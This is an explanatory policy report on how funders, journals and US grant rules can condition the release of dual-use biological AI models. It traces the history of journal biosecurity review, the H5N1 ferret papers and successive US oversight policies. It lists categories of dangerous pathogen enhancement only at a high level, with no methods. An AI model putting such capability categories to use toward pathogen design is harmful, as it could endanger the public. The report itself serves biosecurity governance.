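# Funding and publication conditions for the responsible release of dual-use biological AI

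## Biological AI models and the points where their release can be controlled

Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict how living things work or to design new parts for them. Researchers use them to identify mutations that cause disease and to help design drugs and vaccines. University laboratories build many of these models, and the laboratories need grants to do the work and journals to publish it. A small number of the models could also help someone design a dangerous organism. Biosecurity specialists, who try to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, have therefore asked whether funders and journals should require safety steps as a condition of funding and publication.

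### What the models do

Protein models learn from the sequences of known proteins, the chain-like molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions, and can propose sequences that no organism makes. Structure models take a sequence and predict the shape the chain folds into; Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is the best known. Genome models learn from DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA.

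In Stanford Engineering's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology*, Brian Hie, the Stanford chemical engineer who co-led that work, compares Evo 2 to ChatGPT. Just as a chatbot continues a sentence from its opening words, Evo 2 continues a gene from its opening stretch, sometimes exactly as it appears in nature and sometimes in a version that evolution never produced. The team tested 285 Evo 2 designs for a virus that infects only bacteria, and just 16 worked, according to *Evo 2: One Year Later* by the Arc Institute, the research nonprofit that developed the model with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities.

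Chatbots learn mainly from human writing and answer anyone in plain language, and the leading companies train theirs to refuse questions about biological weapons. A biological model usually takes sequences or structures as input and produces them as output, and its typical user is a scientist with a specific problem. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) argued that chatbots could increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack, while biological models could raise the "ceiling of harm", the worst that a capable attacker could do.

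That division is becoming less clear. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. AI agents can also help novices use specialist tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, cites evaluations in which agents could already do the first steps of choosing and operating a biological tool.

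### Why some capabilities count as dual-use

Dual-use research is research done for good ends whose results someone could also use to cause harm. Pannu's example is gene therapy, where a model that can design a harmless virus to carry a treatment into cells could also help design a virus that evades vaccines. Much of biology is dual-use in a loose sense, so from 2012 US policy singled out a narrow part, called dual-use research of concern (DURC), for special oversight. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a workshop on computer-based biology, includes the 2024 definition, which has since been withdrawn. That definition covered life science research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

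Those rules were developed for laboratory experiments, not AI models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes a way to adapt them. For each category of laboratory work that US policy already flagged for risk assessment, the paper identifies what an AI model would have to be able to do to accomplish or speed up the same work. These "capabilities of concern" are, broadly, the ability to design or predict changes that would make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to counter.

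They would have evaluators test for these abilities rather than for how a model handles a list of named pathogens. They concede that lists give clear rules, but modern biotechnology combines parts from many organisms, and a list can't cover a threat that nobody has yet named. They would also test first for anything that could lead to a pandemic, because a disease that spreads, unlike a toxin, is not self-limiting. Much of this was a forecast when they wrote it, and developers had fully realised and scientifically validated only one of the AI capabilities given as examples.

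A related term, information hazard, means a risk that arises from spreading true information. The usual example is a paper whose methods section includes dangerous detail. A trained model is a less typical case because it may contain no dangerous statements and still let its holder generate them.

### What it means to release a model

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, divides a model into three components: code, training data and weights. The code sets out the architecture and algorithms, and the training data are what the model learns from. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the code can run and alter the model. The code alone does not produce a working model, but anyone who also has the data,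 and the skill and computing power to repeat the training, can produce one. Withholding only the weights therefore makes the model more expensive to obtain but does not prevent others from reproducing it.

A developer can also keep all three components and let people use the model through an application programming interface (API), a hosted service that takes queries and returns results. This lets the developer watch for odd patterns of use, refuse some requests and close accounts. Managed access means releasing a model or dataset only to users who meet set criteria, with stricter criteria for riskier tools. It is already common in commercial biology. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API, but only users who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. Carter and Butchello propose matching access to four levels of risk.

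| Risk level | Example of a model | Who may hold the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that avoid a patient's existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
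| 4, high | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data as validation | Legitimate users whose specific project requires it | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

Most models belong near the top of this table, and Pannu likewise told Congress that only a narrow set of advanced models currently warrants oversight. Academics tend to release models in full whatever their level. Evo 2 seems to fit the description of at least level 2, which would call for some check on who downloads it, but its developers let anyone download it.

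### One project, from proposal to paper

Doctors deliver many gene therapies inside a harmless virus, but some patients are already immune to the virus, which spoils the treatment. A university gene therapy laboratory might want to train a model that designs versions of the virus's outer shell that the patient's immune system will not recognise. This would be a level 3 project on Carter and Butchello's scale, partly because such a model is unlikely to work for other viruses.

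At the proposal stage, the head of the laboratory can drop the idea, the university can decline to submit the proposal, and the funder can reject it or ask for a narrower dataset and a different release plan. The model has not been trained yet, so there is nothing to undo, but there is also nothing to test. A pre-funding review (a check of a proposal's biosafety and biosecurity risks before the funder awards money) therefore has to rely on the project's purpose, planned data and planned release.

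The funder sets terms when it makes the award, and the university accepts them. The funder should include any conditions it will want later, because its leverage afterwards is limited to money it has not yet paid and any future support the laboratory hopes to receive. If the funder stops a payment, the laboratory still keeps the knowledge it has gained.

Next the laboratory collects data by making variants of the shell and measuring how each one behaves. Measurements of what a sequence does are much scarcer than sequences, which is why Carter and Butchello treat new experimental data as a reason to move a model up a level. More people can block the work at this stage than at most others. The university's biosafety committee can refuse the experiments, and whoever controls a restricted database can refuse access. The team can also still restrict access to a dataset or leave it out of training.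 Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect plants, animals and people, and EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop that this removal made ESM3 worse at some tasks that matter to people who study viruses and develop vaccines.

During training, the supplier of computing power could refuse to provide it, though cloud companies and the operators of university clusters have little reason to ask what a biology job is for. Pannu and colleagues recount that a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequences with more than 10^23 computing operations, and that the next administration revoked it in January 2025. When training ends, the weights sit on machines that the laboratory controls. The team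 can then test the model, retrain it or delete it, but a complete reversal is not possible at any later stage.

The next control point is the preprint, a version of the paper that the authors post online before peer review. Staff at a preprint server screen submissions and can reject one, but the laboratory can put the same file on its own website within the hour. Participants at the National Academies workshop described dissemination as "instantly global and permanent". If the laboratory has not released the weights, however, it still controls most of the model's capability.

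A developer gives up control of a model when it uploads the code and weights to a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face. The laboratory, the university or the repository can stop the upload beforehand, but once others have downloaded the model, taking down the page does not remove their copies. Carter and Butchello conclude that when developers share every component openly, some version of the model will probably always be available. Anyone who has a copy can remove the built-in safeguards and pass the model on without oversight.

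Developers often release a biological AI model before its journal paper is published. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that under the traditional route, authors typically release a model when the final paper appears, so editors and reviewers see the work first. In the more open system built around preprints, authors may release it at any stage, and some developers never submit to a journal.

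Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, code and training data with their preprint in February 2025. *Nature* published the paper on March 4, 2026, after a year of peer review. By then, the Arc Institute reports, users had downloaded Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone. If a reviewer had objected to the release in the autumn of 2025, the journal could have refused the paper, but everybody who had the weights would have kept them. A journal can control a model's release only if the authors have not yet released it, though it can still ask them to hold back other unreleased material, such as a new dataset.

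### What makes a requirement a condition

A condition is a safety step that a researcher must take to receive or keep a grant, or to publish a paper in a journal. It has four parts: a duty, a person who checks, the evidence that person accepts, and a penalty. For example, many journals already require authors to deposit genetic sequences in a public database such as GenBank. The duty is to deposit the sequences, the editor checks that this was done, the evidence is the database's reference number, and the penalty is that the journal won't publish the paper.

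The same four parts show how much a strict condition can differ from an empty one. Suppose the funder of the gene-therapy project requires the laboratory to test its model for capabilities of concern before it releases the weights. The funder might accept an attestation, a signed statement that the laboratory has followed the rule or that the rule does not apply. Or it might send the test results to an outside specialist and withhold the last payment until the specialist is satisfied. The requirement has the same wording in both cases, but in the first the laboratory is more or less checking itself.

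Carter and Butchello describe their guidance as "not prescriptive", and a laboratory faces no penalty for ignoring such advice unless a funder makes it a condition of a grant. A voluntary pledge is a duty that people impose on themselves. In 2024, more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, signed a statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign and promised to evaluate their systems for safety and security concerns before release. According to Pannu and colleagues, the signatories did not define the dangerous capabilities they would look for.

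Funding and publication conditions bind only people who want the money or the publication, whereas a law can also bind a private company or a hobbyist. This limit applies even when the funder is a government. The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk biology works through federal funding, and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, it does not prohibit purely computational research unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, is involved. Legislators may also choose to leave gaps in a law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes models used exclusively for scientific research.

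### Four positions

Supporters of grant conditions, such as Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, want funders to review a project's biosafety and biosecurity risks before they pay for it. Others want journals to accept a paper on a risky model only after its authors have taken agreed safety steps, much as journals now ask for a GenBank deposit. Gitter and other defenders of open release would keep open sharing as the default, limit controlled access to very specific needs, and rely mainly on developers' voluntary commitments as a safeguard. Pannu wants Congress to pass legislation giving a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the authority to define which few biological models pose risks to society.

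## How journals have handled dangerous biology papers since 2003

Editors of scientific journals began to plan for dangerous biology papers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed. Security experts had already been alarmed early that year, when Australian scientists trying to develop a rodent contraceptive reported a modified mousepox virus that killed even immunized mice. The experts feared that someone could use the same technique to make smallpox deadlier. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts how George Poste, chair of a US Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, called on biology to "lose its innocence" and warned that if scientists did not start discussing controls, others might impose much harsher ones.

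### The 2003 statement and the Fink report

In January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences held a one-day workshop on the problem, at the urging of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the field's journals. A group of editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day. That meeting led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signatories included Poste and the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*).

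The signatories made two commitments that can conflict. They would publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. They also agreed that if an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its potential benefit to society, the paper should be changed or not published. Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, though they could not yet capture it "with lists or definitions".

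The statement was incomplete as a publication condition. Editors were to check papers, and the penalty was refusal to publish, but the duty was vague and nobody specified what evidence an editor should accept. Each journal would work out its own procedure. Hagmann, in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* (2003), reported that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed US regulation.

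Gerald Fink, an MIT geneticist who had also signed the statement, led a National Academies committee that came closer to a definition. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, lists seven classes of experiment that should have a security review before they begin: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or enable someone to turn it or a toxin into a weapon. The US government later used these classes to guide its own oversight, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), but applied them only to work with specific agents.

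The Fink committee wanted journals to govern themselves, without formal regulation, but doubted how much they could achieve. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) recounts the committee's warning that by the time authors submit a manuscript, they may already have shared much of the information with colleagues and at scientific meetings. The committee therefore focused mainly on reviewing experiments at the earliest stage and treated journals as an extra layer of protection.

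On the committee's recommendation, the US government also set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises federal agencies on risky research. The board coined the term "dual-use research of concern" in 2007, five years before it entered US policy. It could recommend that a journal change or withhold a paper, but could not require the journal to do so.

### Special review in practice

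At ASM's journals, according to *Science Editor*, a referee who saw a security concern ticked a box on the review form to start a special review. The editor then had to make sure that someone had considered the concern before the journal reached a decision. *Science* and *PNAS* asked authors to identify their own work as possible DURC and warned them that the journal might consult security experts. Either method works only if somebody recognises the problem. Authors also have a reason not to declare a concern, because doing so can delay publication.

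A 2005 paper in *Science* described the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 40 to 50 million people. During peer review, questions arose about whether the journal should publish it. The office of the US health secretary raised concerns, and the government asked the advisory board for an opinion. The board approved publication but recommended adding text on the public health benefits. According to the National Academies, *Science* published the paper with an editorial but without the board's recommended changes. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that editors should listen to officials, but that officials "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" because they consider it sensitive.

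Kennedy was relying on a 1985 presidential directive. Under that directive, the government can control the results of basic research it has funded at universities only by classifying them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) describes the effect as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between.

In 2005, a senior health official wrote to *PNAS* to object to a paper that presented a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The journal had already accepted the paper and given reporters advance copies, so they would still have had it even if the journal had decided not to publish. *PNAS* delayed publication while its representatives met government officials, then published the paper as accepted, with a commentary.

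### How many papers editors flagged and refused

Journals do not pool their figures on security review, so the table below brings together scattered counts. The two earliest come from Rappert. The National Academies obtained the later ones from ASM and from Philip Campbell of *Nature*.

| Journals | Period | Manuscripts | Flagged | Refused on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals | Sample taken after the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 sent for extra review | Not reported |
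| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 in biology | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature* | 2015–2016 | Not reported | 6 sent for technical assessment | 0 |
| Nine ASM journals | Annual figure, reported in 2017 | Not reported | 0.04% mentioned a listed agent | 0 |

The rates in the first two rows are about one manuscript in 5,300 and one in 2,600. The advisory board reviewed even fewer manuscripts, only six between 2005 and 2012, and journals eventually published all six.

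Journals very rarely refused to publish dangerous biology papers. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee of only two refusals in more than a decade. One manuscript dealt with defeating diagnostic tests for smallpox and the other modelled anthrax attacks. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Nightingale, 2015) traces both refusals to a single editor, who described them at an international meeting in 2008. The smallpox manuscript's author would not change it to the editor's satisfaction and later published it elsewhere, so the refusal only delayed its release.

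Editors have had more success with persuasion. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several occasions on which an editor got authors to remove or modify details. In 2013, for example, researchers in California found what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin with no known antidote, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their two papers without the genetic sequence. The researchers had agreed to the omission, so the case did not test whether the journal could have required it. Scientists later established that existing antitoxins could block the toxin.

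David Resnik and colleagues at a US government health institute surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

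A second survey, of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, found that only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review and that none had ever refused a paper on biosecurity grounds. About three-quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider the risks. But according to Harris, nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one, so their editors seem not to have expected ever to need it.

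The counts may be low because dangerous papers are very rare or because referees and editors do not recognise them. Rappert finds the low numbers remarkable because US biodefence funding rose by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of it paid for civilian research of the kind most likely to raise concern. British researchers held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 and found that very few had thought about how someone might misuse their work, which supports the second explanation. Harris adds that editors have a conflict of interest, since they see restrictions as an assault on the sharing and replication of results.

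These figures count only flagged manuscripts, so we can't tell from them how many dangerous papers the journals missed. Still, they show that an author who submitted a risky paper had almost no reason to fear a refusal.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The most serious test came from two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both had worked on H5N1, a highly dangerous strain of bird flu then thought to spread only through direct contact, and each reported a modified virus that could pass through the air between ferrets.

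Editors at both journals gave the papers special review, and the advisory board received them in November 2011. In December its members voted unanimously that neither journal should publish the papers in full. They wanted the conclusions published without the methods and mutation data that would let others repeat the experiments, and those details given separately to researchers with a legitimate need. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024), the board's main reason was that the likely benefits, such as better vaccines and better monitoring of wild birds, did not justify the security risk. A group of 40 flu researchers soon began a moratorium that lasted a year.

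The board's compromise depended on a channel for sharing the missing details, but nobody built one, and it wasn't clear who would run it. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers, because one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international.

US law made the problem harder. Francis Collins, then NIH director, told the board that, according to lawyers, it had no authority to redact manuscripts. Classifying the work as secret was impractical because the teams had done it in an open setting. A federal agency that held the missing details might also have had to release them on request, since US freedom of information law covers unclassified government records unless an exemption applies. Harris points out that redacted results may no longer count as "fundamental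 research" because they are not shared broadly, and US researchers may then need an export licence to discuss them with foreign colleagues.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together experts in influenza and public health to consider the papers. They concluded that sharing the details confidentially with scientists around the world would raise "insurmountable practical problems". They also doubted that redaction would achieve much, because the teams had used no novel methods and knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. Some critics thought this outcome was inevitable because so many influenza virologists took part. The WHO and the board also worried about diplomacy. Countries had only just agreed, after years of debate, to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and withholding results from some of those countries could have put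 the agreement at risk.

The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts and new information about the research. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, though not the manuscript as it then stood. The National Academies list the government's inability to make anyone withhold the redacted material among the reasons for the second vote. The board also urged the government to quickly develop a way to control access to sensitive scientific information.

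Before the US advisory board reviewed the revised papers, the Dutch government invoked European export-control law to bar Fouchier from sending his paper to the US journal *Science* without an export licence. He applied for a licence and received one. Unlike the board, the Dutch government could legally stop the paper, but it relied on trade law and acted after *Science* and the board already had the original version.

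Both journals then published the revised papers, including the methods. Susan Ehrlich, a former member of the board, describes in *H5N1* (2014) how the review's secrecy damaged the board's reputation. Leaks and inaccurate reports circulated, and members could not correct them without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

The US government and *Nature*'s editors drew different lessons. In March 2012 the government announced a policy that put the main checks on research at the funding stage, and in April it removed the review of specific experiments from the board's charter. The editors adopted a general policy of not redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers.

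### Why both sides wanted earlier checks

Both sides of the dispute over the bird flu papers mostly agreed that a journal was a poor place to settle it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan who favoured temporarily slowing access to dangerous information, told the National Academies in 2016 that editors and reviewers lack the training to identify dual-use research of concern. He thought it unfair to ask them to screen for it and wanted funding agencies to identify risky projects at the outset. Ehrlich similarly proposed duties for federal funders and the researchers they support, along with a new presidential commission to oversee the work.

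Campbell reached a similar view of the journal stage out of concern for openness. If a journal removes key data or methods, other scientists can't check the result or build on it, and young researchers may avoid a field if they aren't sure they can publish in it. Campbell also asked who would hold the removed data, who would decide who could read it, and how a university or public health laboratory would keep it confidential. Nightingale reports that at the 2008 meeting, before the bird flu dispute, editors already did not want to be the only gatekeepers and asked for review to begin when researchers first conceived a project.

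Those who wanted more control thought that editors would miss dangerous work or lack the power to stop it, while those who wanted openness thought that any effective restriction would damage the science. Both problems are worst once the research is complete, because by then the funder has spent the money, the team has the modified virus in its laboratory, and the researchers' careers depend on the paper.

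Earlier review would not catch everything. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) notes that many concerns become apparent only when researchers write up their findings, and Harris points out that funders may be reluctant to restrict work they asked for. These are good reasons to keep some check at the journal, even if it is a weak one. In later disputes, over another bird flu strain and over the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus, reviewers and editors again decided in favour of publication. Editors in such cases usually asked the authors for more detail about safety and security, and often published an editorial on the work's scientific value.

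### Written policies today and the HKU5 paper

The largest publishers now have fuller rules. Springer, which belongs to the same company as the Nature journals, requires in its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern* that the benefit of publishing a paper outweigh the risk. Editors may seek expert advice or a separate peer review of the dual-use risk, and they decline the paper if the risk is greater. Authors should disclose whether their study falls under any regulations on dual-use research and, if it does, name the authority that approved the work and give the reference number. They should also describe their containment measures if the material could do harm outside the laboratory.

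Springer's policy is much closer to a real condition than the 2003 statement was, because it has a defined duty, checkable evidence and a penalty. Still, Springer expects the risks to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely", and the policy covers what a manuscript contains and doesn't mention code or model weights.

Practice also varies between publishers. In September 2025 the WHO met major publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher, and the WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the discussion. The participants described using the same basic tools: author declarations, expert review and a procedure for escalating difficult cases. They also said that definitions of dual-use research differ, that some researchers are unaware of the issue, and that authors can publish by other routes. They called for more consistent assessment and better management of sensitive data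 and code.

On February 18, 2025, *Cell* published a study by Chen and colleagues, many of whom work or have worked at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They reported that a bat coronavirus, HKU5-CoV-2, could infect human cells. The Science Media Centre collected reactions from experts, one of whom hoped that Chinese laboratories worked to rigid safety standards.

Two American virus experts, W. Ian Lipkin of Columbia University and Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, soon argued that this laboratory had not. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Recent virus research should raise alarm* (2025), which first appeared in *The New York Times*, they accepted that the early stages of the project had not required live virus. But once the team had established that the virus could probably infect human cells, it experimented with fully infectious virus at "BSL-2 plus", a containment level that has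 no standard definition and that Lipkin and Baric considered too low for a potentially dangerous respiratory virus. They thought the team should have used one of the two highest levels.

They objected to how the team had done the research and did not argue that the published findings would help an attacker. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, had already observed that the debate was moving from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. A participant in the 2025 National Academies workshop cited the *Cell* paper as a case of insufficient oversight and as evidence that even peer-reviewed journals can fail.

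Requiring authors to prove that their experiments were approved would probably not have stopped the paper from being published. Lipkin and Baric say that the local biosafety committee had apparently approved the experiments and that the work met national standards, so the authors could have supplied that proof. An editor would have needed a stricter standard than the authors' national one to reject it. Lipkin and Baric therefore want the WHO to set global standards, funders to require proof that researchers meet them, and journals to apply similar standards to the papers they accept. Rejection would have come too late to make these experiments safer, but it might have persuaded the next laboratory to use higher containment.

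## What grant rules have required of risky biology since 2012

In March 2012, while the bird flu papers were still in dispute, the US government moved its main check on risky biology from journals to funders. It has changed the rules six times since. Most of the changes needed no new law, because agencies can set conditions on the grants they give.

| US rule | What triggers review or a stop | Who decides | Penalty |
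|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | One of 15 agents and one of seven effects | Funding agency | Agency refuses or ends the grant |
| 2014 institutional policy | The same, whoever pays for the work | University committee, then funding agency | University can lose other life-science funding too |
| 2014 pause | Certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | White House, with exemptions case by case | No new money |
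| 2017 framework | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Funding agency, advised by a health department panel | Agency refuses the grant or adds terms |
| 2024 combined policy | A longer list of agents and effects, in two categories | University committee and agency, plus the health department for the riskier category | Loss of current or future funding |
| 2025 executive order | Possible dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding agencies, under White House guidance | Suspension or termination of the grant |
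| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent and one of seven outcomes, if the harm could be serious | Funding agency, advised by a new review body | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, called the American system arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. Wolinetz also said officials had developed each policy in reaction to the obvious threat of the moment. That helps explain why the scope changes so much from one row to the next and why officials designed none of the rules mainly for AI models.

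### The 2012 and 2014 rules on dual-use research of concern

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied two filters. A project needed review only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and could also be expected to produce one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful;
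- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural reason;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The first five overlap heavily with the Fink committee's list from 2004. A project that met both tests counted as DURC only if officials judged that someone could directly misapply its results to pose a significant threat.

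Funding agencies had to review their current and proposed projects, assess the risks of each one that qualified, and agree on a risk mitigation plan with the researcher. A plan could change the experiments, add security measures or specify how the team would communicate its results. If no plan reduced the risk enough, the agency could classify the research, refuse or end the funding, or ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily.

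An agency could make the plan a term of a new grant. For an existing grant, the agency was to consider changing the terms and, if that was impossible or undesirable, ask the university to comply voluntarily.

The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use*, issued in September 2014, gave universities their own duties and a year to prepare for them. A lead researcher had to notify a university review committee as soon as a project involved a listed agent. The committee, which needed at least five members, decided whether the work was dual use research of concern (DURC). The university then had 30 days to report the result to the funding agency and 90 days to send a draft risk mitigation plan. Research the committee identified as DURC was not to go ahead until the agency approved the plan.

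This policy covered work with listed agents at any US institution that received federal life-science money, even if a company or charity paid for the experiment. If one laboratory failed to comply, the government could cut funds for other life-science research at the same institution, which gave administrators a reason to watch every laboratory that handled a listed agent.

A notice from NIH (2014) made the policy an enforceable condition of new, renewed and continuing awards. Under the notice, NIH could make a risk mitigation plan a term of the award, and a breach could lead to enforcement action. The plan also covered publication, so a funder could now influence how a researcher described unclassified results, but neither policy gave the funder the power to compel a redaction.

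Both policies counted bioinformatics and modelling as life science. But a model trained on proteins in general does not specifically involve any of the 15 agents, so its developers would normally have had nothing to report.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

"Gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced trait, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. Most such changes are harmless. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals.

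In October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) stopped new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The bird flu dispute and a series of safety incidents at government laboratories prompted the decision. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

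OSTP published guidance for a permanent review system in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted its own version that December, and NIH lifted the pause. The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are pathogens that have been made more transmissible or more virulent and would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Ordinary surveillance and vaccine development fell outside the definition.

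NIH's peer reviewers first judged whether a proposal was good science. If NIH staff thought it might involve an enhanced pathogen, they sent it to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services. The panel considered whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risks. It could recommend funding, funding with extra conditions, or refusal. The review gave people outside NIH a say, but only over proposals that NIH chose to refer.

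### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 the government combined the two DURC policies and the 2017 framework into a single policy. It would "vastly" expand the number of agents, toxins and types of experiment that needed review, according to COGR, an association of US research institutions. Category 1 was a broader version of DURC, and Category 2 covered enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. University committees would assess both. NIH planned to refer Category 2 projects to its parent department, make the final funding decision itself and add any terms to the award notice.

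The 2024 policy also addressed in silico research (research done wholly on computers). It encouraged universities to oversee work that could produce computational models that directly enable someone to design a pandemic pathogen or a novel agent. This provision came much closer to covering biological AI than the earlier rules had, but it was not a condition of funding because it required no review and carried no penalty.

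The 2024 policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. On May 7, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for applying the policy.

The order introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research" into federal funding rules. It told agencies to end funding for this work in countries of concern and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. OSTP and the national security adviser had 120 days to develop that policy, as the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* explains, but they took more than 14 months.

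NIH stopped accepting applications for DGOF research at once, and its *Implementation Update* (June 2025) set out how the agency would suspend or terminate existing work. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged not dangerous. NIH leaders ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. A laboratory could therefore lose access to its funding before NIH had decided whether its work was dangerous. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis.

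### What the July 2026 policy bans and reviews

OSTP approved the current policy on July 20, 2026, and the administration released it on July 28. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) described it as the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research. Under the earlier DURC rules, a researcher could usually continue if the funder approved a risk mitigation plan.

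The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the work it covers into four categories.

| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research, which seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome | Banned |
| Potential DGOF research, which could potentially produce a listed outcome | Allowed after the review body has checked that it is not DGOF |
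| Life-science research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other research abroad that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The seven listed outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Instead of covering 15 listed agents, the rules now apply to any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. The government calls this a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, and Pannu and colleagues recommended a similar shift for testing AI models. The government also dropped the exception for experiments that weaken immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason, though it tells reviewers in a footnote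 to weigh the benefits of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm.

The same part of the policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. These would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear that existing organisms would have little defence against them.

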